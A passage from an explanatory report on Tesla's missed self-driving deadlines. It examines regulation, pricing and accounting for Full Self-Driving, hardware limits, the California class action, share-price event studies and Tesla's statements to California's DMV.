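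Tesla's supposed advantage in scale was also slow to appear. Before the Austin launch, Musk called its technology "a general solution that works anywhere". A year later, Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) quoted Barclays analysts saying that many investors saw the expansion as "somewhat 'slow'". Tesla then registered more robotaxis in Texas than Waymo within four months, so it can produce the cars quickly, but they still keep to low-speed routes inside mapped boundaries.

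### Did regulators cause the delay?

Tesla has often said that its software would be ready before the law was. In July 2025 Musk told investors, "We'll technically be able to do it", assuming regulators approved (Fortune, 2025). We can test this claim by comparing Texas and California, which had very different rules.

Texas passed a law in 2017 that let companies run cars with no one inside if the cars had insurance and a data recorder and could obey traffic laws. Companies needed no special permit until 2026. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use, and a second agency has to approve paid rides. Since 2014, California has also required companies to report every crash during testing, however minor.

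Rules do not appear to have been the main obstacle, because driverless taxis did not reach Texas first, even though Tesla was free to run driverless cars there from September 2017. Members of the public were riding in driverless taxis in San Francisco in February 2022, before anyone could in Texas, and Waymo did not begin its limited service in Austin until 2024. Tesla first carried passengers in Texas without an employee in the car in January 2026, more than eight years after it was free to do so. During that time Musk missed at least ten deadlines for unsupervised driving, and Texas law would have allowed him to meet any of them within the state.

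Tesla gave a more specific version of the argument in July 2026, when analysts asked why its robotaxis numbered in the dozens. "Regulatory situations are different city by city," said Lars Moravy, the vice president of vehicle engineering, in CTV News' account. He said Tesla was expanding one city at a time to meet each set of requirements. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the law in Texas and Florida, the two states where Tesla had opened driverless services, because both bar cities from making their own rules for self-driving cars. Dallas and Houston are under the same state law as Austin, yet Tesla opened there ten months later. No Texas rule required Tesla to keep off highways or to serve its Houston zone with only the 34 cars that Lambert reported.

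Other executives gave different reasons on the same call. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said Tesla wanted to sort out "kinks" in its software and operations with a small fleet first. Elluswamy said Tesla had expanded to several cities, instead of adding cars in one, to make sure its software worked generally. Three months earlier, Musk had named "rigorous validation" as the limiting factor. These explanations fit the pattern of small fleets in easy districts much better than Moravy's does, and they describe the problem Kalra and Paddock had set out ten years before.

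In July 2025 Tesla said it was seeking permission to operate in Arizona, Nevada, Florida and the Bay Area, according to Fortune. Arizona gave it a ride-hailing permit that November. A year later Tesla had still not opened in Phoenix, where Waymo had been selling driverless rides since 2020.

Regulation did cause some delays. Cruise and Waymo had to wait until August 2023 for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Federal standards assume that a car has controls for a driver, which is a problem for vehicles designed without them. Zoox opened in Las Vegas without the federal exemption it needed to charge passengers. In September 2026 federal regulators began examining the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). None of this would have stopped Tesla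 from running ordinary Model Ys without drivers in Texas.

Fear of what regulators may do after a bad crash can also slow a company, even if they have refused it nothing. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, and the service never reopened. When one accident could end the business, a company that is unsure of its software has good reason to keep its fleet small. Waymo faced the same regulators in the same city, and it kept expanding in California after Cruise had gone.

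## What did buyers of Full Self-Driving pay for?

Since October 2016, Tesla has charged customers up to $15,000 for a self-driving package. Its main attraction is unsupervised driving, which no customer's car can yet do. Tesla has also admitted that about four million of the cars it called ready for self-driving will never be capable of it with their original computers.

### The offer in October 2016

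On 19 October 2016 Tesla published an announcement headed "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware", which CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprinted the same day. Musk told reporters that the cars had the cameras and computing power needed for Level 5 autonomy, and that Tesla was shipping about 2,000 of them a week. Judge Rita Lin quoted him in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Tesla kept a similar claim on its website's Autopilot page until August 2024.

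Tesla's order page described a system designed to make short and long trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. It gave no delivery date, and Tesla warned that the feature was "dependent upon extensive software validation and regulatory approval". Customers got their dates from Musk, who was promising that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio, a Californian, paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features, and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving. He says he assumed from the cross-country promise that he would get the self-driving software within a year or two.

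The $3,000 bought very little at first. The first driving feature exclusive to the package, which made the car respond to traffic lights and stop signs, arrived in April 2020. Tesla had already changed the offer in early 2019, when it moved the Enhanced Autopilot features into Full Self-Driving and listed responding to traffic lights and driving on city streets as coming later that year. Customers who ordered after that got some working features on the first day, but Tesla promised them less in writing than it had on its 2016 page.

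### From $8,000 to $15,000 and back

Musk told customers the price would rise as the software improved, which gave them a reason to buy early. In May 2020 he said the package would probably be worth more than $100,000 once the cars could drive themselves with regulators' approval.

| Date | US price of Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | $3,000, plus $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot |
| May 2019 | $6,000, with the Enhanced Autopilot features included |
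| November 2019 | $7,000 |
| July 2020 | $8,000 |
| October 2020 | $10,000 |
| July 2021 | $10,000, or $199 a month |
| January 2022 | $12,000 |
| September 2022 | $15,000 |
| September 2023 | $12,000 |
| April 2024 | $8,000, or $99 a month |
| February 2026 | Subscription only |

By April 2024 Tesla had cut the price back to $8,000, which is what LoSavio had paid for his two packages seven years earlier. Adjusted for inflation, the new price was more than a fifth lower, although the software could do far more. Tesla may have wanted more users, but the cuts are hard to reconcile with Musk's prediction that the package would be worth $100,000.

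Subscribers bear less of the risk of delay than the 2016 buyers, who paid in advance for something that might never arrive. At $99 a month, a subscriber would take almost seven years to spend $8,000 and could cancel at any time. Taneja, the finance chief, said on the April 2026 results call that Tesla had nearly 1.3 million paying Full Self-Driving customers. Most of the growth came from subscriptions, according to the transcript published by Alvarez (2026) as *FULL TRANSCRIPT*. Taneja added that Tesla now treated the software as the product and the car as "only the delivery mechanism".

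### How Tesla accounted for the money

When a company takes payment for something it hasn't fully delivered, it can't yet count the undelivered part as revenue. It records that part as **deferred revenue**, which is a liability because the company still owes the customer what they paid for. For example, if a carmaker sells a $10,000 software package and judges that $6,000 of the price is for features that already work, it records $6,000 as revenue at the sale. The other $4,000 stays in deferred revenue until the carmaker releases the remaining feature two years later.

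| | Cash received | Revenue booked | Deferred revenue remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of sale | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Two years later | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |

The carmaker can spend all the cash from the first day. When it releases the feature, its revenue rises by $4,000 without a new sale, and most of that is profit because it has already paid for most of the work.

Tesla reported deferred revenue of $2.91 billion at the end of 2022, $3.54 billion at the end of 2023 and $3.60 billion at the end of 2024. These balances also cover internet connections, free charging and software updates, so they are an upper limit on the revenue Tesla had deferred for unfinished self-driving features.

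Tesla has counted some of this money as revenue when it released new software. In the last quarter of 2022 it opened the beta to every North American buyer and booked $324 million, about 8 per cent of that quarter's operating profit. In the third quarter of 2024 it booked another $326 million, about 12 per cent of operating profit, for releasing the software on the Cybertruck and for a feature that brings a parked car to its owner. The software released in both quarters required human supervision. Tesla could book the money before delivering a car that drives itself because it accounted for each feature in the package separately. Still, its accountants treated part of the work as unfinished in the years when Musk was predicting success by December.

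### Each new computer was supposed to be enough

| Computer | First fitted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1 | October 2014 | One camera; Tesla never offered an upgrade |
| Hardware 2 | October 2016 | Eight cameras; Musk said it was enough for Level 5 |
| Hardware 2.5 | August 2017 | A second processor and backup wiring |
| Hardware 3 | April 2019 | Tesla's own chip, built for neural networks |
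| Hardware 4 | January 2023 | More memory and sharper cameras |

Hardware 2 proved too weak within two years. In 2018 Karpathy said Tesla had trained neural networks too large for the computers in its cars. Tesla designed Hardware 3 to run them and fitted it free for customers who had bought Full Self-Driving outright. When it introduced subscriptions in 2021, it asked subscribers with older computers to pay $1,500 for the same upgrade, then cut the price to $1,000 within days. In 2022 one owner in Washington State won a court order for a free upgrade, but he won by default, so the court did not test Tesla's defence.

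In April 2019 Musk told investors that new Teslas had everything they needed for self-driving and that only the software had to improve. He began to back away from that claim on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2024. He said Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving, which would be "painful and difficult". He added that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

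On the April 2026 call, a shareholder asked how Hardware 3 cars would reach unsupervised driving. Musk replied that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability". He said Tesla had once thought otherwise, but that Hardware 3 had only an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a processor can read data from memory. Hardware 3 can read 48 gigabytes a second and Hardware 4 can read 384, according to 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026). Suppose a neural network takes up 4 gigabytes and the computer has to read all of it for each decision. Hardware 3 could then make at most 12 decisions a second, and Hardware 4 at most 96. At 70 miles per hour, the older car would travel almost nine feet between decisions, and the newer one about a foot. Engineers can shrink the network, as Tesla did for the reduced software it began sending to Hardware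 3 cars in June 2026, but a smaller network usually drives worse.

Musk's admission also applies to the cars from 2016, because their Hardware 2 is even weaker. By Tesla's own account, no car it built before 2023 can drive unsupervised with its original equipment. Musk said the upgrade needs new cameras and a new computer, though in 2016 he had said the original ones were sufficient. The claim that the original equipment is sufficient has held up better for Hardware 4, which Tesla uses in its Model Y robotaxis, but only inside their mapped zones.

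### What Tesla has offered owners

About four million cars have Hardware 3, according to an estimate in 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). Far fewer of their owners paid for Full Self-Driving, because Tesla has only 1.3 million paying customers, some of whom have newer cars.

In April 2026 Musk offered buyers of the package either a discount on trading in their car for one with Hardware 4 or a replacement computer and cameras for their existing car. He said service centres would be too slow at making the replacements, so Tesla would need to set up "micro-factories" in large cities. He also expected it would eventually make sense to convert every Hardware 3 car so it could join the taxi fleet.

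By August Tesla had given no timetable for the upgrades. That month a group of enthusiasts reported fitting a Hardware 4 computer to a 2022 Model 3. They had not finished the conversion, but the car could be driven and its first new camera worked, which suggests that the upgrade is feasible. Sina Auto cited an outside estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 per car if Tesla sold it. At that price, converting all four million cars would cost $12 billion to $20 billion. Tesla's investment budget for 2026 was a little over $25 billion, so it has a strong reason to prefer trade-ins.

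A shareholder question about the upgrades was among the five most popular submitted for the October 2026 results call, but Tesla skipped it, Lambert reported. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, an owner asked whether people with Hardware 3 could transfer their package to a new car and get a discount for their years of waiting. Musk said yes, but gave no discount amount, start date or conditions. Two days later, Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, pointed out that Tesla's website still listed its transfer programme as having ended on 31 March.

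Owners who accept such an offer will have to buy another Tesla to get what they were told the first one could do. They will still have to supervise the new car, even with version 15 of the software, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November.

### The California class action

LoSavio and other owners sued Tesla in September 2022, accusing it of fraud, negligence and breaking California's consumer-protection laws. They also made warranty claims, which the court dismissed in 2024. The remaining case rests on the statements that the cars had the hardware for full self-driving and that a Tesla would soon cross the country by itself.

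The parties have spent much of the time since then arguing about whether LoSavio can sue on behalf of other buyers. In a class action, one person brings a claim for a whole group, which matters here because few people would pay lawyers to recover $8,000. The judge must first certify the class, which requires her to find that the members' claims have enough in common to decide together. In a false-advertising case, the members usually need to have seen the same advertisement.

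In August 2025, Judge Lin certified classes of California buyers who had paid for Full Self-Driving between October 2016 and July 2024, excluding those who had agreed to settle disputes with Tesla in private arbitration. She also certified a group seeking an order to stop Tesla from repeating the hardware claim until it is true. She rejected the cross-country promise as a basis for the classes because Musk had made it only four times and one of his tweets about it drew around 300 responses.

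Judge Lin treated the hardware statement differently because of how Tesla sells cars. The company has no independent dealers and does not use traditional advertising, so its website was the main source of written information about the package. She inferred that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read Tesla's description of it. Tesla produced figures showing that more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000, or one in 800, opened the Autopilot page. She replied that most visitors had not come to buy Full Self-Driving, and that the claim had also appeared at times on the pages for individual models.

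Tesla denies misleading anyone. It argues that its website made the feature conditional on validation and regulatory approval, and that its manuals and contracts made it "crystal clear" that the software assisted drivers and did not replace them. Judge Lin did not think these warnings cancelled out the hardware claim. A buyer could believe that the car had the right equipment and was only waiting for approval, and the manuals described only what the car could do at the time. The plaintiffs also produced evidence that Tesla had never applied for approval to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California.

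Tesla appealed, and the judge paused the case in January 2026. *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) introduced a brief supporting the company. The Chamber argued that a customer could order the package at a Tesla sales centre for its existing features without ever seeing the Autopilot page, and that such a customer could not have lost money because of the statement on it.

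On 16 October 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Tesla and threw out the classes. They found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reported that the drivers have since asked the full court to rehear the appeal and clarify the standard for such cases. The court grants few such requests.

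No court has yet decided in this case whether the hardware statement was false or whether Tesla owes anyone a refund. LoSavio can still pursue his own claim. Musk's April 2026 admission, which came after Judge Lin's ruling, should help LoSavio show that the statement was wrong about his car. But to prove fraud, he must also show that Tesla knew it was wrong, and Musk's remark that the company once believed in Hardware 3 supports the defence. Negligent misrepresentation is easier to prove because it requires only that Tesla had no reasonable grounds for the statement. The two sides also disagree about damages. LoSavio wants the full price back, arguing that the package was worthless, while Tesla can point to years of supervised driving features that many owners use.

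Owners have also sued outside the United States. In a class action filed in Australia's Federal Court in 2025, they make a similar claim that the cars lack the hardware for full self-driving, and they also complain about sudden braking and battery range.

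## Did the promises raise money and lift share prices?

Investors put billions of dollars into Tesla and its competitors while the companies were missing their promised dates for self-driving cars. In May 2019, Elon Musk pitched self-driving to investors while Tesla was selling them shares and bonds. It is much harder to show that they paid more because of the pitch, and the evidence from share prices is mixed.

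### Autonomy Day and the 2019 share sale

Tesla held its Autonomy Day for investors on 22 April 2019, where Musk forecast over a million robotaxis for 2020. Tesla was due to report its first-quarter results two days later, and Dennin noted in *Tesla Autonomy Day* that the timing had "raised some eyebrows". Tesla reported that it had lost $702 million in the quarter and that its cash had fallen to $2.2 billion, the lowest in three years. Musk had said several times in 2018 that the company would not need to raise more capital.

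On 2 May Tesla announced that it would do so after all. By the next day it had raised $2.35 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla raises $2.35 billion in boosted debt and stock offerings* (2019). About $750 million came from shares at $243 each. The other $1.6 billion came from convertible bonds, which pay interest and which holders can exchange for shares at a fixed price. The banks then used their option to buy 15 per cent more, which brought the total to $2.7 billion, the maximum Krisher (2019) had reported. Musk bought $25 million of the shares himself.

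On the morning of the announcement, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup hosted a call between Musk and potential buyers. Two people who dialled in told Bloomberg that Musk called autonomy a fundamental driver for Tesla and the key to becoming a "half-trillion dollar market cap company" (*Elon Musk said to make US$500B autonomy pitch to investors*, BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Tesla was then worth about $42 billion, so he was describing a twelvefold rise.

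Tesla was more restrained in writing. The business summary in its *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2019) mentions Autopilot as an option on its cars, but not robotaxis. The company planned to use the money to "further strengthen our balance sheet" and for general corporate purposes. It warned that its guidance had been inaccurate in the past, for example on the timing of new production lines. A week earlier, Tesla had told shareholders in its *TSLA Update Letter 2019 1Q* (2019) that it expected its new computer and software to make its vehicles fully autonomous, subject to regulatory approval.

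The pitch is fairly well documented, though the evidence comes from two anonymous accounts of a private call. Its effect on buyers has to be inferred. The analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times mostly attributed the demand to relief that Tesla would not run short of cash. Bruce Clark of the credit-rating agency Moody's said the money would go toward repaying $566 million of debt in November, shipping cars to Europe and covering losses if American demand weakened.

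The bonds' terms suggest that buyers were also paying for a chance of large gains. They accepted 2 per cent interest when Tesla's ordinary bonds yielded roughly 8 per cent. In return they could convert the bonds to shares at about $310 each, which was worth doing only if the share price rose by more than 27.5 per cent. Self-driving was one reason to expect such a rise, but so were the Model Y and the new Shanghai factory.

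Tesla's shares fell about 14 per cent between the last close before Autonomy Day and 1 May, and kept falling after the sale, to $179 in early June. In November 2020, though, Tesla's market value passed half a trillion dollars, and anyone who had bought at $243 had about eleven times their money. Tesla still had no robotaxis, but it had become profitable, opened its Shanghai factory and won a place in the S&P 500 share index. It also raised about $12 billion by selling shares in 2020, several times as much as in 2019.

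### How much of Tesla's value depends on robotaxis?

In July 2026, Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times the profit analysts expected over the next year, Reuters reported. The company was worth about $1.48 trillion, which implies an expected profit of roughly $8.9 billion. At 30 times expected profit, already a high multiple for a large company, Tesla would have been worth about $270 billion. More than four-fifths of its value therefore depended on growth that investors expected beyond that year.

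This calculation does not show where investors expected the growth to come from. Reuters attributed the valuation to the promise of robotaxis and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In June 2024, ARK Invest, a fund manager that owns Tesla shares, forecast that robotaxis would account for nearly 90 per cent of the company's value in 2029. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla "being worth a lot of money" and being worth basically nothing.

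After the July 2026 results, analysts' estimates of what a Tesla share should cost ranged from $130 at Wells Fargo to $485 at Cantor Fitzgerald, according to 金融界's *美股集体收跌纳指大跌超2% 特斯拉暴跌14%！全球科技股估值逻辑迎来拐点* (2026). The analysts were all looking at the same accounts, so a gap that wide mostly reflects different guesses about businesses that do not yet make money.

### Musk's pay

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give Musk about 424 million shares over ten years, in twelve parts. He earns each part only if Tesla reaches a set market value, from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meets an operating target. Eight of the operating targets concern profit. The other four are 20 million cars delivered, 1 million robots delivered, 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation and 10 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions.

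Tesla is far from both self-driving targets. It had 1.48 million active subscriptions in mid-2026, about 15 per cent of the number required. It had 1,958 vehicles on its Texas register in December, about 0.2 per cent of the million required.

The subscription target may not require unsupervised driving. The award defines Full Self-Driving as a system that provides "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", and a supervised Level 2 system could arguably meet that definition. Musk could therefore earn one part of the award by selling supervised software, if Tesla also reached the required market value.

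The award gives Musk a financial reason to predict early dates, because they may help to sell subscriptions and support the share price. But it came too late to explain his forecasts from 2015 to 2024. His previous award, from 2018, had no self-driving targets, though it required Tesla's market value to rise from $100 billion to $650 billion in stages. He already owned about a fifth of the company, so he had a strong interest in its share price under either award.

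### Cruise, Uber and Waymo

Other firms' valuations are useful because investors or analysts were pricing a self-driving business by itself, without a car company attached.

| Date | Business | Value | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Cruise | $11.5 billion | SoftBank, as an investor |
| October 2018 | Cruise | $14.6 billion | Honda, as an investor |
| May 2019 | Cruise | $19 billion | T. Rowe Price and others, as investors |
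| January 2021 | Cruise | $30 billion | Microsoft and others, as investors |
| April 2019 | Uber's self-driving unit | $7.25 billion | Toyota, Denso and SoftBank, as investors |
| December 2020 | Uber's self-driving unit | About $4 billion | Aurora, as the buyer |
| August 2018 | Waymo | $175 billion | Morgan Stanley, as an estimate |
| September 2019 | Waymo | $105 billion | Morgan Stanley, as an estimate |
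| March 2020 | Waymo | About $30 billion | Outside investors |
| October 2024 | Waymo | More than $45 billion | Outside investors |
| February 2026 | Waymo | $126 billion | Outside investors |

Cruise raised money at rising prices both before and after it missed its 2019 launch. SoftBank's 2018 deal protected it against a late product, because it agreed to pay $900 million at once and another $1.35 billion only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. General Motors' shares rose nearly 13 per cent on the day of the announcement. In 2022, General Motors bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and took over the second payment. SoftBank had more than doubled its money, even though Cruise was over two years past its launch date.

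General Motors forecast $50 billion in revenue for Cruise nine months after Cruise's $30 billion valuation, so the forecast cannot have caused that valuation. It could have helped to justify maintaining it.

In April 2019, three weeks before listing on the stock market, Uber sold a stake in its self-driving unit. The deal showed investors in the listing what outsiders would pay for a unit that had no product. But it valued the unit at $7.25 billion, only about 9 per cent of Uber's $82 billion value at the listing. Uber was also more cautious with these investors than in its internal plans of 2016, telling them to expect "a long period of hybrid autonomy" in which human drivers and self-driving cars worked side by side.

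Waymo's valuation fell when the company got behind schedule. In 2019 Morgan Stanley cut its 2018 estimate of $175 billion by 40 per cent, partly because Waymo was keeping safety drivers in its cars for longer than the bank had assumed. The first outside investors then bought in at a valuation far below even the reduced estimate. The valuation recovered once Waymo was carrying large numbers of paying passengers, but no investor has yet bought in at $175 billion or more.

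### How an event study works

To find out whether a statement moved a share price, economists use an **event study**. They start from the share's actual return on the day, which is its percentage rise or fall, and subtract the return they would have expected if the statement had never happened. Cunha, Lobão and Alves (2025), in *Social Media, Market Regulation and CEO Influence*, call the difference the abnormal return:

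abnormal return = actual return − expected return

In the simplest version, the expected return depends only on the market:

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *b* measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and *a* is its usual daily drift, which is close to zero. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, such as the 90 trading days before the event. Suppose a share usually moves twice as much as the market, so *b* is 2. If the market falls 1 per cent and the share falls 5 per cent, the expected return is −2 per cent and the abnormal return is −3 per cent.

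An event study removes the effect of the general market. It cannot separate two pieces of company news that arrive together.

### The fall of 23 July 2026

Tesla's shares fell on 23 July 2026, the day after Musk and his executives spoke more cautiously about robotaxis on their results call. Reuters reported during trading that the shares were down 9.8 per cent, a loss of more than $140 billion in value. They closed down 14.52 per cent (闫, 2026, *US stocks plunge as Alphabet, Tesla shares tumble, oil prices rise*), which works out at a loss of about $215 billion. The S&P 500 fell 1.21 per cent and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 2.15 per cent.

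If Tesla usually moves twice as much as the S&P 500, its expected return was −2.4 per cent and its abnormal return was −12.1 per cent, a loss of about $180 billion. If it usually moves in line with the Nasdaq, the abnormal return was −12.4 per cent. By either method, the market accounts for only a small part of the fall.

Investors also had other news to react to besides the guarded tone. Tesla reported adjusted earnings of $0.33 a share when analysts expected $0.50, and its operating profit fell 57 per cent from a year earlier. It spent $1.09 billion more cash than it brought in. Musk also told investors to expect a "massive capex year", meaning heavy spending on factories, computers and robots. If analysts had cut their profit forecasts by 12 per cent and still valued Tesla at 166 times earnings, the shares would have fallen 12 per cent without anyone changing their mind about robotaxis.

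Outside events probably hurt Tesla's shares more than most companies'. 闫 reports that oil rose above $100 a barrel and the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose above 4.7 per cent. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, on which most of Tesla's share price depends. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7 per cent the same day after it raised its own spending plans, so investors were also reacting against AI spending in general.

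Commentators disagreed about what had caused the fall. Huang (2026), in *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check*, wrote that Musk's caution attracted as much attention as the weak results. But Chris Pierce, an analyst at Needham, attributed the fall to weak car margins and disappointing results in the energy business, and thought the long-term case for Tesla's self-driving had grown stronger (quoted in 金融界, *特斯拉(TSLA.US)绩后股价暴跌超13% 华尔街称AI投资拖累利润及现金流 机器人业务成估值关键*, 2026). Morgan Stanley cut its price target to $400 because of the cash Tesla was spending.

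Researchers could get closer to an answer with minute-by-minute prices from after-hours trading. Tesla publishes its results before it holds its earnings call, so any price change between the two should reflect the results, and a sudden change during the call might reflect something an executive said. *The Effect of CEO Public Behaviour on the Company's Valuation* used this kind of high-frequency data to study several public controversies involving Musk in late 2023, and found sudden jumps in both the price and the volatility of Tesla's shares afterwards. Those controversies were about erratic statements, not self-driving dates.

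### Days with less other news

A few robotaxi announcements did not coincide with quarterly results. For each, the table gives Tesla's return minus the S&P 500's on the first day investors could react.

| Date | News | Tesla | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2019 | Musk had forecast a million robotaxis for 2020 | +0.4% | +0.9% | −0.4 |
| 8 April 2024 | Musk had set 8 August for unveiling a robotaxi | +4.9% | 0.0% | +4.9 |
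| 11 July 2024 | Bloomberg reported that the unveiling would slip to October | −8.4% | −0.9% | −7.6 |
| 11 October 2024 | Tesla had unveiled the Cybercab, and Musk had given new dates | −8.8% | +0.6% | −9.4 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Austin service had opened | +8.2% | +1.0% | +7.3 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded returns. If Tesla's shares are assumed to move twice as much as the market, each difference would change by less than one percentage point and none would change sign.

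Musk's boldest forecast, made at Autonomy Day, had almost no effect on Tesla's share price. The event ran past the close of trading in New York, and the next day the shares rose less than the market. The largest fall in the table followed an event full of promises, apparently because investors had expected more detail about how Tesla would keep them. Tesla's shares rose most after it opened an actual service, even though the service had about a dozen cars, each with an employee inside.

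The table is only suggestive. Tesla's shares often move 3 or 4 per cent in a day for no obvious reason, so the results for April 2019 and April 2024 could easily be noise. The April 2024 rise also followed a drop on the previous trading day, after Reuters reported that Tesla had scrapped a cheaper car. The table covers memorable days chosen with hindsight, so it does not show the average effect of a robotaxi announcement.

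### A study of Musk's tweets

Cunha and colleagues collected 3,158 of Musk's tweets from 2012 to 2021, of which 943 were about Tesla. To separate the effects of different tweets, they used only the first Tesla tweet of a month, and only if there was no other within five days. That left 33 events. They estimated expected returns in two ways, one based on the market alone and the other adding factors such as company size and profitability.

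Six of the 33 events had a statistically significant abnormal return over the five trading days starting with the tweet. The test was loose enough that chance alone would produce about three. On the day of the tweet, 15 events had significant returns under the second method, and 11 of those were rises. Cunha and colleagues stress that 15 is fewer than half, but it is far more than chance would produce.

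The tweets may not have caused those returns, because Musk often tweets when Tesla has news. The largest rise, 13 per cent on 25 February 2014, came on a day when Morgan Stanley more than doubled its price target for Tesla. The researchers compared all 621 days that had a Tesla tweet with the days that had none, and found no significant difference in how often abnormal returns occurred. That comparison is questionable, because their model implies abnormal returns on 25 per cent of days without a tweet, but they counted only 202 in 2,420 days, or about 8 per cent.

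The study concludes that investors could not reliably make money by trading on Musk's tweets. This is limited evidence about self-driving promises, because the study treats a tweet about a delivery record the same as one about autonomy. None of its 33 events falls between 5 April 2018 and 15 April 2020, so it leaves out Autonomy Day and the share sale. Musk also gave most of his dates in interviews and on results calls rather than in tweets.

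Musk's statements can move Tesla's share price when they are specific and surprising. In August 2018 the shares rose about 6 per cent after he tweeted that he might take Tesla private, a claim that US regulators later called false and misleading. A buyout would have paid shareholders a stated price within months. By contrast, investors had already heard him say several times that self-driving would arrive "next year".

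### Do investors already discount the dates?

A defender of Tesla could argue that its investors know Musk is usually late and buy the shares for the chance that he eventually succeeds. In April 2019 he forecast robotaxis in 2020. An investor who added six years to that forecast would have learned nothing new when Tesla missed the deadline, and would have expected robotaxis in 2026, about when Tesla's first ones without an employee in the car appeared.

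Even an investor who believed the promised dates has little reason to sell in a panic when Tesla misses one. Suppose half of Tesla's $1.48 trillion value comes from robotaxis, and investors require a return of 10 per cent a year. A one-year delay reduces the present value of that half from $740 billion to about $673 billion, which lowers the company's total value by 4.5 per cent. If investors decided that robotaxis would never work, the total would fall by 50 per cent. Whether robotaxis will ever work therefore affects the value far more than when they arrive, which helps to explain how Tesla's shares could rise so much during a decade of missed deadlines.

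Analysts' comments after the July 2026 fall fit this view. 金融界 reported that several banks still considered robotaxis and Optimus the core of Tesla's long-term value, even as they lowered their profit forecasts.

But investors do seem to pay some attention to dates. In July 2024 Tesla's shares fell more than 8 per cent on news of a two-month delay to a presentation. By the calculation above, a two-month delay to the whole robotaxi business should have lowered the share price by less than 1 per cent. Some of the fall was probably profit-taking, since the shares had risen 44 per cent in eleven trading days. Some investors may also have taken the delay as a sign of deeper trouble.

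The dates can do harm even when investors discount them. An investor who adds six years to every forecast still believes that robotaxis are coming, and a new date each year may help sustain that belief. An event study would miss this effect because it measures price changes around particular days, and the effect would build up over years.

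## Did Tesla believe its dates, and why did investors lose in court?

Some Tesla shareholders sued Elon Musk and the company for fraud, claiming that his dates had led them to pay too much for their shares. Their main case ended in defeat in December 2025. American courts do not treat a wrong forecast as fraud in itself. Investors must also show that the person who made it meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless, so much depended on what Musk believed.

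### What Tesla told California's regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for self-driving cars. In November 2020, a month after the Full Self-Driving beta came out, Tesla told the DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to things such as road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December a Tesla lawyer, Eric Williams, added that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving "is an autonomous system", Carscoops reported.

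In the passage The Deep Dive published, Williams also wrote that Tesla did not expect changes that would make City Streets, the feature that steers on ordinary roads, responsible for all of the driving, so even the final release would be Level 2. That same month, Musk said at an award ceremony that he was "extremely confident of achieving full autonomy" and releasing it to customers the next year. When the moderator asked whether he meant Level 5, he nodded and said, "Yes, yes," according to NBC Bay Area.

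California DMV officials asked Tesla about Musk's claims in a call on 9 March 2021, and the agency later released its notes under the state's public-records law (California DMV, 2021). According to the notes, the Tesla engineer CJ Moore said that Musk's tweet about Level 5 "does not match engineering reality". Driver interventions would have to fall to one every one or two million miles before Tesla could move above Level 2. Tesla's staff explained that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", but they could not say whether that rate would bring the car to Level 5 by the end of the year.

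Tesla had far too little data to know. The pilot had 824 cars, 753 of them driven by employees, and they had covered about 153,000 miles on City Streets. Even if no driver had intervened, Tesla could have concluded from the 3/*n* rule only that interventions came less than once per 51,000 miles, about a twentieth of the lower target.

The notes are an official's paraphrase of Moore, not a quotation, as Engadget's *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full Self-Driving timeline* points out. Tesla also had a reason to be modest with the DMV, because it would need permits for anything above Level 2. Musk had the opposite incentive when he spoke to investors. Still, Williams's letter is hard to reconcile with Musk's forecast. Tesla could have been planning a later product that went beyond City Streets, but Musk was promising customers Level 5 within about a year, and a car that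 needs supervision on city streets is not Level 5.

### The 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a nearly four-minute video of a car driving on side streets, on a highway and through a parking lot while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. Musk tweeted that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)" (Fortune, 2023).

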